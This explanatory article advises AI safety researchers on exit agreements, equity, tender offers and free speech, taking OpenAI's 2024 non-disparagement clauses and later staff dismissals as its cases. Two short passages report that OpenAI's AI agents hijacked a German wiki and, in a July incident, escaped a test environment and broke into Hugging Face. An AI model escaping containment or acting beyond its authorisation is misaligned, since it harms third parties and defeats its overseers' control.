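# Career lessons for AI safety researchers from OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements

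## What OpenAI's exit agreements required, and how they were withdrawn

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a frontier lab, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models. Until May 2024 it asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it for the rest of their lives, and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. On 17 May 2024, Piper (2024) revealed the practice in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Within a week OpenAI had apologised, dropped the promise from its standard exit papers and begun releasing former staff from it. The contracts leaked, so people considering a job at a frontier lab can see how a line in the papers employees signed on joining led to a lifelong ban on criticising the company.

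### How OpenAI paid its staff

Employees usually earn equity, a stake in the company, by staying, and the part they have already earned is called vested equity. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract that governed staff equity, set the usual startup schedule. Nothing vested until the first anniversary of a grant, a wait known as the vesting cliff, when a quarter vested at once. The rest vested in equal monthly parts over the next three years, so someone who left after two years had earned half. Vox reported that equity often made up most of what OpenAI's employees expected to earn, and they tended to think of the vested part as they would of salary already in the bank.

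OpenAI granted staff profit participation units (PPUs), which are claims on future profits, rather than ordinary shares. Staff held them through holding companies named Aestas, and the cover page of the Aestas agreement carries a warning that there may never be any profits. Holders could not sell their units without OpenAI's consent. Because OpenAI was private, there was no stock market to sell on, and cash came almost entirely from tender offers, in which a private company lets staff sell equity to investors. OpenAI had held three by June 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024): one in mid-2021, one in spring 2023, and one from November 2023 to March 2024. A staff share sale in February 2024 valued the company at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson*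 (2024). Many early employees were therefore millionaires on paper, but they could get cash only when OpenAI held a sale and let them take part.

The exit papers combined several promises that are easy to confuse. A general release is a promise not to bring legal claims against the company. A confidentiality agreement forbids revealing the company's non-public information. Such agreements are standard in the technology industry, and OpenAI's staff signed one on joining. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even when the critic uses only public facts or gives a personal opinion. Lawyers and employees objected to OpenAI's use of vested equity to extract the release and the non-disparagement clause.

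### How the papers worked together

The first requirement was in the equity documents. Under the Aestas agreement, anyone who left had 60 days to sign a "general release of claims" covering everything up to the day of departure. If they did not, OpenAI would cancel all their units, including vested ones, and they would have to return any payouts received since leaving.

A new hire who read that line closely would have expected little more than a waiver of lawsuits. But the same clause required the release to be in a form "acceptable to the Company", which left the drafting to OpenAI. The agreement protected a few of the leaver's rights from the release, such as the right to have the company cover certain legal liabilities, but none of those protections concerned what a former employee could say in public.

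Employees received the second piece when they resigned. The exit papers that Vox obtained and published (OpenAI, 2024) began with a short letter confirming the employee's last day of work, with notes on expense claims and key cards. In the same letter, OpenAI told the employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". The release was a separate contract of 25 numbered paragraphs.

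A contract normally needs each side to give something. Under paragraph 1, all OpenAI gave the employee for signing was permission to keep their vested units, with no severance pay. Vox asked four experts in employment and labour law about the arrangement, and one of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

In return the employee gave up nearly every legal claim against the company, including claims over whistleblowing and retaliation, though not the right to give information to government agencies. The other duties went well past a waiver of claims:

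| Paragraph | What the employee accepted |
|---|---|
| 10 | Keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant or close family, and answer for any leak by them |
| 11 | Pay damages for a breach, and risk losing the equity and paying OpenAI's legal fees |
| 12 | Keep all proprietary information confidential, a category that took in policies, staffing and practices |
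| 14 | Make no disparaging or derogatory statement "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" |
| 24 | Sign within seven days, or the offer lapses |

Paragraph 14 had no end date and no exception for true statements. It did make exceptions for court orders and for rights that people cannot legally sign away, such as workers' right to organise. A court might not have enforced the rest, but few departing employees would have wanted to risk their equity to find out.

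Paragraph 10, which barred people who signed from telling former colleagues what they had signed, probably did as much to keep the system going as the threat to equity. The next person to resign was therefore just as unprepared for the contract. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

The Aestas agreement allowed 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven. One employee asked for another week to read them and was told that the signature was due within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Most people signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who refused, believed at the time that he was giving up a very large sum.

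Another former employee declined the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then dropped the threat to cancel his units and instead told him that without a signature "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". CNBC saw the same language. The practical difference was small for someone holding units in a private company, since they could not turn the units into cash without a buyer. The Aestas agreement gave OpenAI's management the power to exclude him by letting it choose who could take part in each tender offer, at what price and for how many units.

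Two further clauses worried people who had already left. One let the company buy out a former employee's units at any time for their "Fair Market Value". Former staff told CNBC that for each grant they had filed a form with the US tax authority listing that value as $0, and they asked whether OpenAI could now take the units for nothing. The form recorded the value on the day of the grant, which could differ from the value years later, and OpenAI replied that it had never required a repurchase at $0. The other clause allowed the company to reduce units to zero on particular grounds, which made it narrower than Vox's description of it as applying to any employee OpenAI dismissed. However, one of those grounds, a good-faith finding that keeping the person as a member would be "materially adverse" to the company's interests, could be interpreted broadly.

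### The week of 17 May 2024

Piper's first report came out days after the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI. Leike's first public message was just "I resigned", and people wondered why so few former employees had anything to say. Piper had seen the exit agreement and reported that it barred former employees from ever criticizing OpenAI or admitting that the agreement existed.

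After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson sent Piper a statement saying that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to OpenAI told her that this changed the policy as they understood it. Asked whether it did, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

Sam Altman, the chief executive, responded on X the next day. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that OpenAI had never clawed any back. He conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision on cancelling equity and called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. "i did not know this was happening and i should have", he wrote. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a somewhat different account in a message that leaked to Vox. He wrote that the provision had been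 there since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had lasted.

On 22 May Vox published a second report, this time with documents. Altman's signature appears three times on the last page of the Aestas agreement, dated 10 April 2023. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then head of human resources, signed the exit letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release.

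Altman signed a contract under which departing employees could lose vested units, but his signature doesn't show whether he had read that clause. It is about fifty pages in, and chief executives do sign long documents that their lawyers have prepared. The clause also refers only to a general release, not to criticism. Kwon is harder to excuse, because he signed as the company's general counsel and the demand was in one plain sentence of a short letter. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge, and received an apology from Kwon but no direct answer.

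At least one former insider did not believe Altman. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) quoted an attached declaration by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how involved he was. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a direct competitor, and his declaration is one person's testimony in a bitter case, but his willingness to make it to a court gives it some weight.

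No one has produced a case of OpenAI cancelling vested equity, so its claim never to have done so has held up better than Altman's claim of ignorance. But the complaint was about the threat to cancel equity, and hardly anyone alleged that OpenAI had carried it out. The evidence for the threat is OpenAI's own letter, its emails to people who asked for more time, and the second set of papers about tender offers. The threat could work without any cancellations if people signed to keep their equity. In the memo withdrawing the policy, which CNBC read, OpenAI acknowledged that leavers might have been told they had to sign to keep their units.

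### Whom the release covered

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions from staff at the company's weekly meeting on 22 May. That evening OpenAI told Vox in a fuller statement that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". On 23 May it wrote to former staff, promising not to cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed the exit papers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The article reported that OpenAI had released "a majority" of past employees from the clauses.

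Some people therefore stayed bound by mutual clauses, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee. People senior enough to negotiate their own departure are the most likely to have such a clause, and outsiders would most like to hear their opinion of the company. OpenAI's statement named nobody in this group. OpenAI had also told Vox that it was contacting those who had signed "a standard exit agreement", so the position of anyone with an altered version is unclear. Not everyone who left before 2019, when the equity provision came in, received a message, but those who wrote to the human resources department could get a release.

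Under the release, when OpenAI waived one provision, the others stayed in force unless it expressly waived them too. A person freed from the ban on criticism could therefore still be bound by the secrecy clause not to mention that the ban had existed. At least one former employee wrote back to ask permission before saying anything in public, and received it. Confidentiality agreements stayed in force for everyone.

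The messages of 23 May also did not address the tender offers. In late May a former employee asked OpenAI in writing whether it would exclude anyone from future sales, and under what circumstances. He had no answer by 11 June, when CNBC reported that former staff had faced a $2 million limit in at least two earlier sales, compared with $10 million for current staff, and that people who had gone to competitors had to sell through a separate channel. OpenAI told CNBC that all eligible current and former employees had been offered the chance to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed. That is hard to reconcile with papers stating that one man would not be eligible because he had not signed.

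Later that month OpenAI reversed most of these policies. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) described a new document in which OpenAI set the same sale limit for current and former staff, let people working at competitors take part in sales, and promised not to force buyouts. Current employees still had priority when holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy.

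That exception mattered in December 2024, when the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI equity from about 400 current and former employees, who together held $2 billion in eligible equity. Current staff could sell up to $10 million each, while former staff were guaranteed only $2 million and could sell more if the offer had room (Goldman, 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*). Former employees were again among the sellers in a planned sale of about $6 billion the following summer (Clark, 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*).

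## What to check in a job offer, and how much money it takes to refuse

Reading the contract before signing it, as new employees are usually advised to do, would not have been enough at OpenAI, because the papers people signed on joining did not contain the ban on criticism. The same problem comes with any clause in which an employee agrees to sign something later on terms the company will write, since she can't read those terms before she accepts the job.

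Candidates should ask for the exit agreement before they join. Ideally, the company attaches it to the employment contract and promises to require nothing further, since it could otherwise change its standard agreement before the employee leaves. A company with no standard agreement can instead state in the offer letter that the employee will keep vested equity whether or not they sign anything when they leave.

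### Questions to put to the employer

For the other questions, a good model is the wording a former employee used when he wrote to OpenAI about tender offers in late May 2024. CNBC reported that he asked whether the company would exclude anyone from them "under any circumstances" and worded a question about forced sales the same way. This wording is useful because a company can truthfully say it has never cancelled anyone's vested equity and still keep the power to do so. To answer his questions directly, OpenAI would have had to either promise never to do these things or list the circumstances in which it might.

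A candidate should ask about buybacks as well as cancellation, because a company that cannot cancel vested equity may still be able to buy it, as OpenAI could until it changed its policy in June 2024. Even a buyback at a fair price can cost the employee money if the company chooses the date, since it can buy just before a funding round raises the valuation.

At a private company, it also matters who decides which equity holders may sell in a tender offer. It helps to know the sales limit for former staff, when they can sell, any penalty for joining a competitor, and how long a person must have held the equity. Under OpenAI's earlier rules, former employees typically sold months after current ones, according to CNBC. In the December 2024 sale, sellers could offer only equity that OpenAI had issued more than two years earlier, according to Fortune (2024). Someone who had stayed eighteen months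 could have held a large vested stake without the right to sell any of it in that sale.

The vesting cliff matters most to someone who might leave or lose the job in the first year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says he was fired just before his cliff, with close to $1 million of equity at stake, and that OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed the exit papers. He refused. This is his account, but it illustrates the risk that a company can use equity to buy a signature from someone who is just short of the cliff and has not yet earned any.

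Other things to check are how long the lockup would last if the company listed on a stock exchange, whether it would treat former employees the same as current ones, and when tax falls due. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) notes that staff at private companies may owe tax on their equity before they can sell any of it, so a grant can leave someone rich on paper but short of cash.

### Bargaining with an offer in hand

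An anonymous employee of one AI lab argues that people have unusual influence over a lab between receiving an offer and accepting it, because the lab has chosen them and doesn't want to lose them to a rival. The employee claims to have seen offer holders win concessions and to have heard recruiters say that candidates' requests affect a lab's strategy. The employee advises candidates to present a request politely, as a remaining doubt that would make the decision easy once resolved, and to tell the recruiter why if they turn the offer down.

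This evidence is thin because it comes from one anonymous person who named no lab and no concession. The employee also pointed to Google, which let a Pentagon contract lapse after many of its staff protested, but a candidate writing to a recruiter has much less power than a large part of the workforce.

Changes to vesting cliffs are better evidence that competition for staff can change contract terms. OpenAI halved its twelve-month cliff in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was ending the cliff altogether. Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) attributed this to competition for researchers. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the aim was to encourage new employees to take risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ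 Says* (2025). Under the old policy, they might have feared dismissal before their first equity vested.

However, OpenAI changed the cliff for everyone, and that change affected when people start to earn equity, not what they may say after leaving. In May 2024, after press coverage and anger among its own staff, OpenAI relaxed its limits on what former employees may say. A candidate can probably get copies of documents and written answers, which are easy for a company to provide. A personal exception to the standard equity contract is much harder to win, except perhaps for a researcher whom several labs want. Asking is worthwhile even if the company refuses to show its exit papers, because the candidate learns this while she can still walk away without losing anything.

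### What Kokotajlo's refusal cost

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. In a public statement that June, he wrote that the exit papers and his exchanges with OpenAI had made clear he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he did not sign. He and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided that his freedom to speak up in future was worth more. He told OpenAI he considered the policy unethical and could not sign, and OpenAI accepted his decision.

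In a LessWrong thread started by a user called simeon_c, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity he risked was hard to value but probably came to at least 85% of his family's net worth. "But we are doing fine, please don't worry about us," he added. TIME put the equity at about $2 million. If both numbers are right, the family had other assets of up to about $350,000. How long that would have lasted depends on how much of it they could spend, since net worth includes assets such as a house or a pension that can't easily be used for living expenses.

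Kokotajlo most likely kept his units. OpenAI's promise of 23 May 2024 not to cancel vested units, which Bloomberg reported, also covered people who had refused to sign. He left in April, so his 60 days to sign cannot have run out before the end of May, and OpenAI withdrew the threat before it could have carried it out. Later accounts fit this. The introductions to his interviews with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion* both say he risked millions but don't say he lost them. A commenter in the LessWrong thread wrote that OpenAI had been pushed to "give back" his units, but given these dates, OpenAI had probably never taken them.

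When he made the decision, he expected to lose the equity, and he could not have known that a news story would save it within weeks. In the same thread, he wrote that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it, that he was not yet certain what he wanted to say about OpenAI, and that media attention scared him a bit.

### A worked example

Kokotajlo's 85% measures how much a person stands to lose, but not their runway, which is how long they can live without a salary. Either can change without the other.

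A researcher at a private lab has $200,000 in savings, spends $100,000 a year, and holds $1.5 million in vested units that she cannot currently sell. When she leaves, the lab asks her to sign a non-disparagement clause and threatens to cancel her units if she refuses. In a second version, she has already sold $600,000 of units in a tender offer while still employed, and kept $360,000 after tax.

| | No sale before leaving | $600,000 of units sold first |
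|---|---|---|
| Money she can spend | $200,000 | $560,000 |
| Vested units still at risk | $1,500,000 | $900,000 |
| Share of her wealth at risk | 88% | 62% |
| Runway | 2 years | 5.6 years |

After the sale she still stands to lose $900,000, which is more than most people ever save. But she can go more than five years without a salary, long enough to retrain, start an organisation or wait out a legal dispute. If she had only two years' money and had to pay a lawyer out of it, she would have to look for work fairly soon, perhaps at a company that does business with the one she wants to criticise.

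How long her money lasts depends as much on her spending as on the sale. If she had let her spending rise to $200,000 a year, the same $560,000 would last 2.8 years, not much longer than her original savings would have lasted on the lower budget. Current staff have usually had better access to tender offers than former staff, so it is better to sell before resigning, and preferably before any dispute begins.

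### Share sales and lockups in 2025 and 2026

A real employee could make that sale only when her employer let her. By June 2026, OpenAI had held at least eight share sales in five years, which brought its employees more than $9 billion, according to figures from The Information that Wilson reported. In August 2026 it completed another sale of about $7 billion, open to current and former staff, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 李's article *IPO前再套现* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic, which is younger, held its first sale in May 2025 and arranged another in early 2026.

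People who sold early gave up a lot of money. OpenAI's valuation rose almost tenfold in two and a half years, from $86 billion in February 2024, although each unit gained less because new investors diluted the existing holders. An early sale makes more sense as insurance than as an investment. The researcher in the example gets 3.6 extra years of runway from her sale whatever happens to the valuation, and she keeps most of her units in case it rises.

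Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months to start a company selling training data to frontier labs. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares, a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He cannot sell them until OpenAI has listed and the lockup has ended. He advised his former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could, because he thought the valuation could halve after a listing but was unlikely to double.

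Under the twelve-month cliff that OpenAI used until April 2025, Ho would have left with no equity. The new terms gave him equity worth $700,000 on paper, but no money to live on. OpenAI's $7 billion share sale closed within weeks of his departure. He could not take part, possibly because OpenAI still required employees to hold their shares for a minimum period, which was two years in 2024. He may have to wait a long time to sell. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but had not announced a date when 李 wrote in August.

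Anthropic's staff are in a different position since the company listed in November 2026. Once shares trade publicly, a holder no longer needs the company to organise a sale or to accept her as a seller. She only has to wait for the lockup to release her shares, and Anthropic's does so in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) took the schedule from the prospectus, the document a company publishes for investors before listing:

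| Date | Shares released, up to |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Shortly after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion |

Further releases follow over about a year. The first release covered shares held by current and former employees and consultants, and by directors and officers other than the founders, so people who had left did not have to wait longer than those who stayed. These figures are totals, and one person's share may be small. Waiting is also risky, since the stock opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $88.30 by the end of that week.

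Once a company is publicly listed, it can no longer pressure a departing employee to sign an exit agreement by controlling who can sell shares, as OpenAI still could after it dropped the threat of cancellation. It also cannot cancel shares she has already sold. Her unsold equity still depends on the contract, so a candidate at a listed company should also ask whether it can be cancelled.

### Who can afford to refuse

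Readers may object that this advice suits people who already have money. Kokotajlo's family had other assets. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, when he left Anthropic in September 2026 before any of his Anthropic equity had vested. A junior researcher with debts and a first grant of equity has neither other assets nor equity from a previous job, and can't sell units in a tender offer until one takes place.

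The objection is largely right, though high salaries weaken it for some people. By one informal estimate, mid-level engineers and researchers at the large labs earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. That leaves nearly $300,000 in cash before tax, and someone who lives on much less than that can save a year's expenses fairly quickly. The objection still holds for lower-paid staff and for a researcher supporting a large family in an expensive city.

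In the LessWrong thread, simeon_c proposed that donors who fund AI safety work should compensate people like Kokotajlo. Simeon_c thought repaying everything he had lost might be too much, but that repaying a substantial part would reward him and encourage others to refuse. Another commenter thought the money would do more good in court, because cancelling vested equity over a refusal to sign seemed unlikely to survive a legal challenge, and a precedent would protect every former employee. Winning in court would also prevent OpenAI from keeping the equity while donors covered the loss. A third participant came to think that legal defence was a slightly better use of money, but that both were probably worth funding.

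The case for legal defence looks stronger in hindsight. If donors had fully reimbursed Kokotajlo that spring, they would probably have spent about $2 million replacing units he ended up keeping. Donors could avoid this by making a loan that the refuser repays if they keep their equity, or by giving a smaller grant for living costs. For the researcher in the example, two more years of expenses would cost $200,000, while replacing her units would cost $1.5 million. Any fund would have to exist and be well known before people resign, because OpenAI gave some departing employees only seven days to sign. Unlike savings, donors' money also lets a company dismiss a critic as paid by its opponents.

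Labs could reduce the problem by paying some staff in cash instead of equity, but companies prefer equity because it is cheaper for them. On the salary estimate above, paying a thousand people this way would cost a lab roughly $600 million more in cash each year. A candidate can still ask for a higher salary and a smaller equity grant. She would gain less if the company does well, but an exit agreement couldn't put the extra salary at risk.

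## What the freedom to criticise an employer is worth

Kokotajlo refused to sign before he was sure what he wanted to say about OpenAI. The usual argument for keeping the freedom to criticise is less about the person who leaves than about everybody else, who has few other ways to learn how a frontier lab behaves:

1. People who leave a frontier lab know things that outsiders need to know.
2. A non-disparagement clause covers opinions and public facts, so it does more than protect the company's secrets.
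3. If the clause is itself secret, outsiders can't tell worried leavers from contented ones, so nobody's silence tells them anything.

If all three are true, a leaver who signs takes something away from the public as well as from herself.

### What leavers know and may say

An incident at OpenAI supports the claim that insiders know things outsiders need to know. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months before independent researchers revealed it to the public.

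But an employee who had revealed the hijacking would have broken her confidentiality agreement, whether or not she had also promised not to criticise the company. The non-disparagement clause adds a ban on expressing a judgement. Suppose someone has read a lab's internal test results and later says in public that she no longer trusts its management. She has revealed no results, but her opinion is informative because she has seen them. A non-disparagement clause like OpenAI's forbids her from giving that opinion, which a confidentiality agreement alone would allow.

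### Ten leavers

Suppose ten people leave a lab and four of them have serious concerns. If nobody has signed an agreement not to criticise the lab and three of the four speak up, the chance that one of the seven silent leavers is worried is 1 in 7. If all ten have signed and stay silent, the chance is 4 in 10. Outsiders can't work out even that number, because they don't know how many of the ten were worried.

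| | Three of the four worried leavers speak | One of the four speaks | All ten have signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent leavers | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Worried people among them | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Chance that a silent leaver is worried | 14% | 33% | 40% |

An outsider will misread the silence unless she knows about the clause, in which case she will ignore it. If she doesn't know about it and thinks each worried leaver has a three in four chance of speaking up, independently of the others, she will expect four worried leavers to all stay quiet only once in 256 times. She will reasonably but wrongly conclude that there weren't four worried people.

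The middle column shows how much the evidence from silence depends on the share of worried people who would speak if they could. If only one in four would, you can learn little from silence even without a clause. OpenAI's release of its former staff from the clause suggests that many people stay quiet anyway. Piper, who broke the original story, wrote that the overwhelming majority of those who received the release message made no immediate public comment. One former employee who had been under the clause suggested that some people still feared retaliation, some were taking their time, and most either didn't want to be linked to a controversy or didn't want to disparage a former employer.

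So the silence of people who are free to speak is weaker evidence than the first column implies. But when fewer people are willing to speak, outsiders lose more if one of them signs a non-disparagement agreement.

### Former staff in policy jobs

Some former OpenAI employees had moved to jobs where they might have to judge AI companies. In the weeks after the releases began, critics listed former staff who might have signed, including at least 12 who worked on AI policy and 6 who worked on safety evaluations. The critics worried that these people had promised not to criticise OpenAI, stood to lose equity if they broke the promise, and had told nobody.

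The former employee who had been under the clause defended them. He argued that people in such jobs already avoid attacking particular companies because they don't want to look partisan. Several of the jobs require them to give up their equity, and some people may have forgotten the clause or been willing to ignore it. He thought it unfair to allege a serious breach of trust without evidence that the agreement had changed what anyone said or decided. His critics asked how anyone could find such evidence, since a person who keeps the promise just doesn't say certain things. One added that even if an official could truthfully swear the agreement had never influenced her, outsiders would have no good reason to believe her.

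The defender is right that a signature doesn't prove bias, but the critics didn't need to prove it. An employer filling an evaluation post has to know about a conflict of interest to decide whether it matters, and OpenAI's secrecy clause barred candidates from mentioning the conflict. Both sides could accept one of the defender's proposed remedies, that people entering independent leadership posts declare they have no conflicts of interest, including legal obligations to a former employer. A researcher who may later want to work for a regulator or an outside evaluator therefore has a selfish reason not to sign.

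### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic, like OpenAI, used secret clauses, according to Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. In the summer of 2024 he wrote in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal that promise. He relied on private information. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, but thought the effect on public debate was "similarly bad".

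Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity. It had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, which offer departing staff extra pay, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had been removing these terms since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. Anyone who had signed them was now free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point".

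Habryka objected to the word "unclear", because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade any mention of the non-disparagement clause. A former employee who had left in 2022 confirmed that his own agreement was "very explicit" about this. Anthropic then said it did not deny offering confidential non-disparagement agreements. It had released the former employee from his entire agreement, and he did not think the company had behaved that badly. Another person, who left in June 2023, had never been offered a non-disparagement agreement. Habryka was therefore right about the secrecy, but no one has contradicted Anthropic's claim about vested equity. Anthropic's promise did not cover mutual agreements, which the company would continue to honour, and did not clearly free everyone to criticise it on subjects other than safety.

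A startup founder in the same discussion defended the practice. The founder had received severance templates from an investor and a law firm, and both contained a non-disparagement clause and a secrecy clause. On this view, a person who would rather speak can turn down the money, and the company is paying to avoid a public quarrel in which it can't easily answer. Explaining why it dismissed someone may expose it to a lawsuit or reveal confidential details about other staff.

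The person leaving is in a very different position if the company is offering new money than if it is threatening equity she has already earned. If the lab in the earlier worked example offered its researcher $75,000 in severance for her signature, refusing would mean giving up enough to cover nine months of expenses, but she would keep everything she had earned. Under OpenAI's terms, refusing would put most of her wealth at risk. New money can still be hard to refuse if there is enough of it, as there was in Aschenbrenner's case.

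Habryka's point holds for the public, because the ten former employees in the example are equally silent whether the lab paid or threatened them. So a lab can fairly pay severance for a waiver of lawsuits, but if it wants the public to trust it, it shouldn't use severance to buy silence about its conduct, especially in secret.

### What confidentiality still forbids

Someone who refuses every exit agreement is still bound by the confidentiality agreement she signed on joining. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about this limit, known as "Right to Warn", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *OpenAI #8*. The signatories argued that current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the labs to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies themselves.

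The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" called on AI labs to commit to dropping non-disparagement clauses that cover risk-related criticism and to setting up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body. It also asked them to support open criticism that doesn't reveal trade secrets, and not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

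Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought the fourth and last request was a serious mistake. He wrote that it would let safety staff decide for themselves whether to reveal secrets, some of which could be dangerous. He also thought it would damage the trust that had so far let lab employees voice worries about AI in public as long as they didn't share confidential information. He would have accepted a narrower request that protected discussion of risk but not the release of confidential material. thezvi, who supported the other three requests, also thought the fourth was "asking a lot".

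The letter contained little new information about any lab's conduct. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the accompanying press coverage, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The article suggested that the confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. The signatories may also have had nothing more serious to report, and outsiders couldn't tell which was true. One signatory, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about and had signed to support the principle.

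Someone who refuses a non-disparagement clause can expect to keep the right to call a lab reckless, but usually not the right to publish the document that would prove it.

### What the law adds

OpenAI's 2024 non-disparagement clause might not have been enforceable. One lawyer, who was not licensed in California and had not seen the contracts, argued that a "general release" ordinarily means a waiver of lawsuits, so employees who agreed to sign one had not agreed to a lifelong ban on criticism. A company also can't usually impose new terms without giving something new in return, and the employees already owned their vested units. The lawyer said these arguments might not apply if the contract defined a release more broadly, or if the company added a benefit, such as a promise not to criticise the employee.

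The exit papers support this argument because they offered staff nothing new in return for signing, but staff had accepted from the start, in the equity agreement, that OpenAI would draft the release, which weakens the argument. OpenAI withdrew the clause before any court had to decide which reading was right.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier labs from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate. Larger developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, which meets part of what the Right to Warn signatories wanted. But the act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety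 incidents, and it doesn't protect them if they tell a journalist.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report AI dangers or violations to federal officials, to Congress or inside their company. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025, so anyone planning to rely on it should check whether it has since become law.

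Neither measure is much help to someone who wants to share information with an outside safety organisation. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Nolan quoted in October 2026, knew of no law that protected such disclosures and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

### The firings of October 2026

Bullock was commenting on OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, which the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in.

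A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had acted within the company's norms at the time, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation. Korbak, who wrote that "talking to METR was my job," said OpenAI had told him orally, not in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

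Wang said she heard she was fired for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had permission for recruiting work, had asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and, when she opened a sensitive message by accident, reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. He said he kept his managers informed, understood that senior people supported the work, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three denied leaking to the press. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

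OpenAI rejected that explanation. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quoted a public statement of 9 October in which OpenAI said that "a thorough investigation" had led to the dismissals. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed. OpenAI said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it did not fire people for raising concerns.

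The company also praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. They feared it would use the firings as a reason to end outside audits, and the company replied that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It did not describe the violations, but said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

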